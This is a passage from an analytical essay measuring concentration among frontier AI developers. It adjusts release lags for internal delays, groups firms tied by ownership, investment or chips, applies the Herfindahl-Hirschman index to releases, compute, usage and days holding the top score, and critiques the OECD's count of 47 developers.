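where each delay is the time between having a model in-house and releasing it. The table applies this to Ergo's public lag of 175 days. Amazon's delay is unknown, so the rows show three possibilities.

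| Amazon's delay | Lag if Anthropic's delay was 63 days | Lag if Anthropic's delay was 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 238 days | 280 days |
| 30 days | 208 days | 250 days |
| 60 days | 178 days | 220 days |

The two delays should start from the same stage. If Amazon's starts at first internal use, Anthropic's should too, so the last column is the better one.

A follower's delay can be substantial. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model by the end of August, but didn't announce Muse Spark Open, probably the same model, until mid-October. Judging Meta by its open weights would have put it at least six weeks further behind than it was.

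Followers probably hold models back for less time on average than leaders do. A follower gains attention by releasing quickly, and its model adds less danger if better ones are already on sale. The net correction would then be between zero and two months for general capability, and possibly more for hacking.

Better estimates would require developers to publish the date their staff first used each model. Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI labs, and it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Its three proposed measurements would not supply these dates, because they cover AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and compute use.

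### Grouping companies that are tied together

At the end of August 2026, eight developers were within eight points of the leader: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Several have financial ties to one another. Google has invested in Anthropic, and Alibaba in Moonshot. SpaceX owns xAI and rents chips to Anthropic and Google. Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

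The table below shows how much these ties affect the count. It counts developers as one cluster if they are tied to each other, directly or through other developers. Each row also includes the ties from the rows above it.

| Ties that join developers | What changes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 |
| Common ownership | SpaceX takes xAI's place | 8 |
| Large investments | Google joins Anthropic, and Alibaba joins Moonshot | 6 |
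| Renting chips from each other | SpaceX joins Google and Anthropic | 5 |
| Renting chips from the same supplier | OpenAI joins Anthropic, Google and SpaceX | 4 |

xAI's merger with SpaceX doesn't lower the count, because SpaceX had no frontier developer of its own. A merger lowers the count only if both companies were already in the group.

Counting shared chip makers as ties would put nearly all the developers in one cluster, since most depend on Nvidia, and the cluster would show only that they share a supplier.

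Grouping developers by owner is the best way to count independent decisions, because an owner can decide what to train and when to release it, while a minority investor usually can't. Google is a minority investor in Anthropic, but the two compete for the same customers, and both have held the top score. Grouping by supplier makes more sense when the question is who could be cut off from chips, since losing one large supplier could slow several developers at once.

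Grouping linked companies lowers the count but hardly changes its trend. Eight developers were within ten points in June 2024. Counting Google with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI, in which Microsoft is the largest corporate investor, leaves six. In August 2026, the developers within ten points were the same as those within eight points, so their number also falls from eight to six. Grouping companies only at the later date would show a decline that comes entirely from the change of method.

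Business ties can also determine who gets to use a withheld model. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all train their own models, were among the partners with access to Mythos Preview. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites the restricted release as an example of how early partnerships with large incumbents can give an unfair advantage and make it harder for customers to switch.

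A company that further trains someone else's open-weight model is even more dependent. Suppose ten start-ups do this with Kimi K3, and each ends up within eight points of the leader. The number of companies selling such models would rise from eight to 18, but the number that can pretrain one would still be eight. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, all ten start-ups would lose their source of better base models at once. In practice, the effect on the ten-point group has been small. Leaving out Stability AI reduced the group only from six companies to five at the end of 2023.

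### Weighting developers by their shares

A count gives every member of the group the same weight. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) gives more weight to firms with larger shares. It squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same HHI. Four firms with 25% of the market each have an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and 10,000/2,500 = 4.

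Now suppose one firm has 70% of the market and three others have 10% each. The HHI is 5,200, equivalent to 1.9 equal firms. If ten new firms with 1% each replace one of the 10% firms, the number of firms more than triples, from four to 13. But the market stays about as concentrated as before, because the HHI falls only to 5,110, equivalent to 2.0 equal firms.

The HHI can also reflect company ties. Treating two tied firms with shares *a* and *b* as one raises the index by 2*ab*, so combining two large firms raises it far more than combining two small ones.

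Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the HHI for each stage of the industry, from minerals to finished models. Developers in 2025 score about 490, the same as a market of about 20 equal-sized firms. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score about 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

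The comparison with chip suppliers is convincing, but the index of 490 is weak evidence about frontier developers. Akimitsu counts released models, and the sample includes 164 "frontier models" for 2025 alone. The index is equivalent to 20 equal developers, but at most eight have been within ten points of the leader at any one time, so it must cover a much broader group.

Counting releases also gives a minor model the same weight as a leading one. If one developer releases the best model in the world and another releases nine small ones, their shares are 10% and 90%. The HHI is 8,200, and the developer of the small models appears to dominate. A company can raise its share by releasing each model in more sizes, even if its capabilities don't change.

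Other kinds of share give very different results. The last two rows below apply the formula to Epoch AI's compute estimates and to the number of days each developer has held the top ECI score.

| Share of | HHI | Equivalent number of equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025 | 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 20, 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Compute of five American developers, December 2025 | 2,215 | 4.5 |
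| Days with the top ECI score, March 2023 to August 2026 | 6,760 | 1.5 |

The compute row overstates concentration because it includes only those five. Counting Google and Anthropic as one in that row would add about 1,000 points and reduce the equivalent number to 3.1. The last row is also strict, since a developer that is always a close second gets no share. But both rows measure things that matter at the frontier, and both show far more concentration than 20 equal developers would.

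### Concentration by country

Akimitsu also groups the models by country. The country-level HHI rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a drop from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8.

The 2026 figure comes from only 23 models released through July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 models among three countries gives 5,539. Moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the index to 4,934.

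The data for 2025, the last full year, are more reliable. Chinese organizations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,040, and the other 17 models could add at most about 110. So the index rose by about 1,100 points between 2023 and 2025, and the jump in 2026 could easily shrink once the year is complete.

This index can rise even if the number of developers doesn't fall. If 50 Chinese and 50 American developers each released the same number of models, the country HHI would be 5,000 and the developer HHI only 100. The number of developers in the two countries could double without changing the country HHI.

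### Usage on OpenRouter

Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American developers had 33%, according to Akimitsu. These shares give an HHI by country of about 5,445, close to the figure for releases in 2026.

OpenRouter lets programmers reach many companies' models through one service and switch between them easily. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the companies' own apps, businesses that buy directly from a developer or through a large cloud provider, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. The first two omissions mostly hide use of American models, while the third hides use of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Akimitsu warns that the data are a snapshot of one platform and not a census.

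A share of activity can also be very different from a share of revenue. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Suppose activity means tokens, and every Chinese model costs a tenth as much as an American one. For every 100 tokens, Chinese developers would then earn 66 × 0.1 = 6.6 units of revenue and American developers 33, so the Chinese share of their combined revenue would be about 17%. Real prices vary much more, but a low share of revenue fits Epoch AI's finding that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

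The platform's data is more useful as evidence that customers are willing to switch. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading models and developers change often. The working-paper version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* adds data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which serves many large companies, and reports the same turnover. It also finds that no single model dominates every kind of use. A developer some way behind the leader can therefore win customers, but winning them doesn't make it a frontier developer.

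### The OECD's 47 developers

The largest reported increase comes from the OECD, which counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models rose from 22 to 453.

In effect, a developer counts in the OECD's figures if it has a publicly available model with a listed price on the public website of a cloud provider that sells access to AI models. According to the OECD's *AIKoD data*, software collects these prices, and the OECD then matches the models with their benchmark results. There is no minimum score, so a developer doesn't need a strong model to qualify. A company that has further trained someone else's model could qualify if the OECD lists it as the developer.

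The number of models is even easier to inflate. The OECD treats two models as different if they differ in any of six characteristics, including the date of the latest update and the amount of text the model can handle at once, so one model with two text limits counts as two. The number of models rose twentyfold because the number of developers rose fivefold and the average number of models per developer rose fourfold, from about 2.4 to 9.6.

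Some of the rise in the OECD's count of developers must come from wider coverage. By the end of 2023, at least eleven organizations had released their own language models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The OECD counted nine developers in January 2024. Any of the eleven that it missed would have looked like a new entrant when a cloud provider in the database began selling its model. Akimitsu's sample, which isn't limited to models sold through the cloud, has 121 models from 2023, compared with the OECD's 22.

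The database now covers 51 cloud providers in 11 countries, and the OECD says new providers appear every month. The OECD also warns that the database may miss some providers because access to websites in China and elsewhere is limited. Without a list of developers at both dates, outsiders can't separate new companies from old ones that the database had missed. But real entry probably explains much of the increase. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, an earlier OECD paper, had already found that the number of market players was growing, and Demirer and colleagues found rapid growth on OpenRouter, driven heavily by open-source entrants.

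Few of those new developers were near the frontier. The ECI's ten-point group had five members at the end of 2023 and between five and eight in April 2026, so it grew by at most three while the OECD's count grew by 38. Only 11 to 13 developers had reached GPT-4's March 2023 score by April 2026, so at least 34 of the 47 had no ECI score that high. A few of those may be missing from the index, as ByteDance and Tencent are.

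The OECD also has a narrower count of developers, those on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, which grew from two to eight over three years. A model is on this frontier if no other model offers the same quality for less money. Suppose two models have a quality of 50 and cost $1 and $2 per million tokens, and a third has a quality of 30 and costs 10 cents. The $2 model is off the frontier because the $1 model is just as good, but the 10-cent model is on it, although it is much worse than either.

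Some of the eight developers may therefore be counted because their models are cheap, and a developer with an excellent but expensive model could be left out. The growth from two to eight is good evidence that buyers can get good value from more developers, but weaker evidence that more developers are close to the best model. The OECD still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic".
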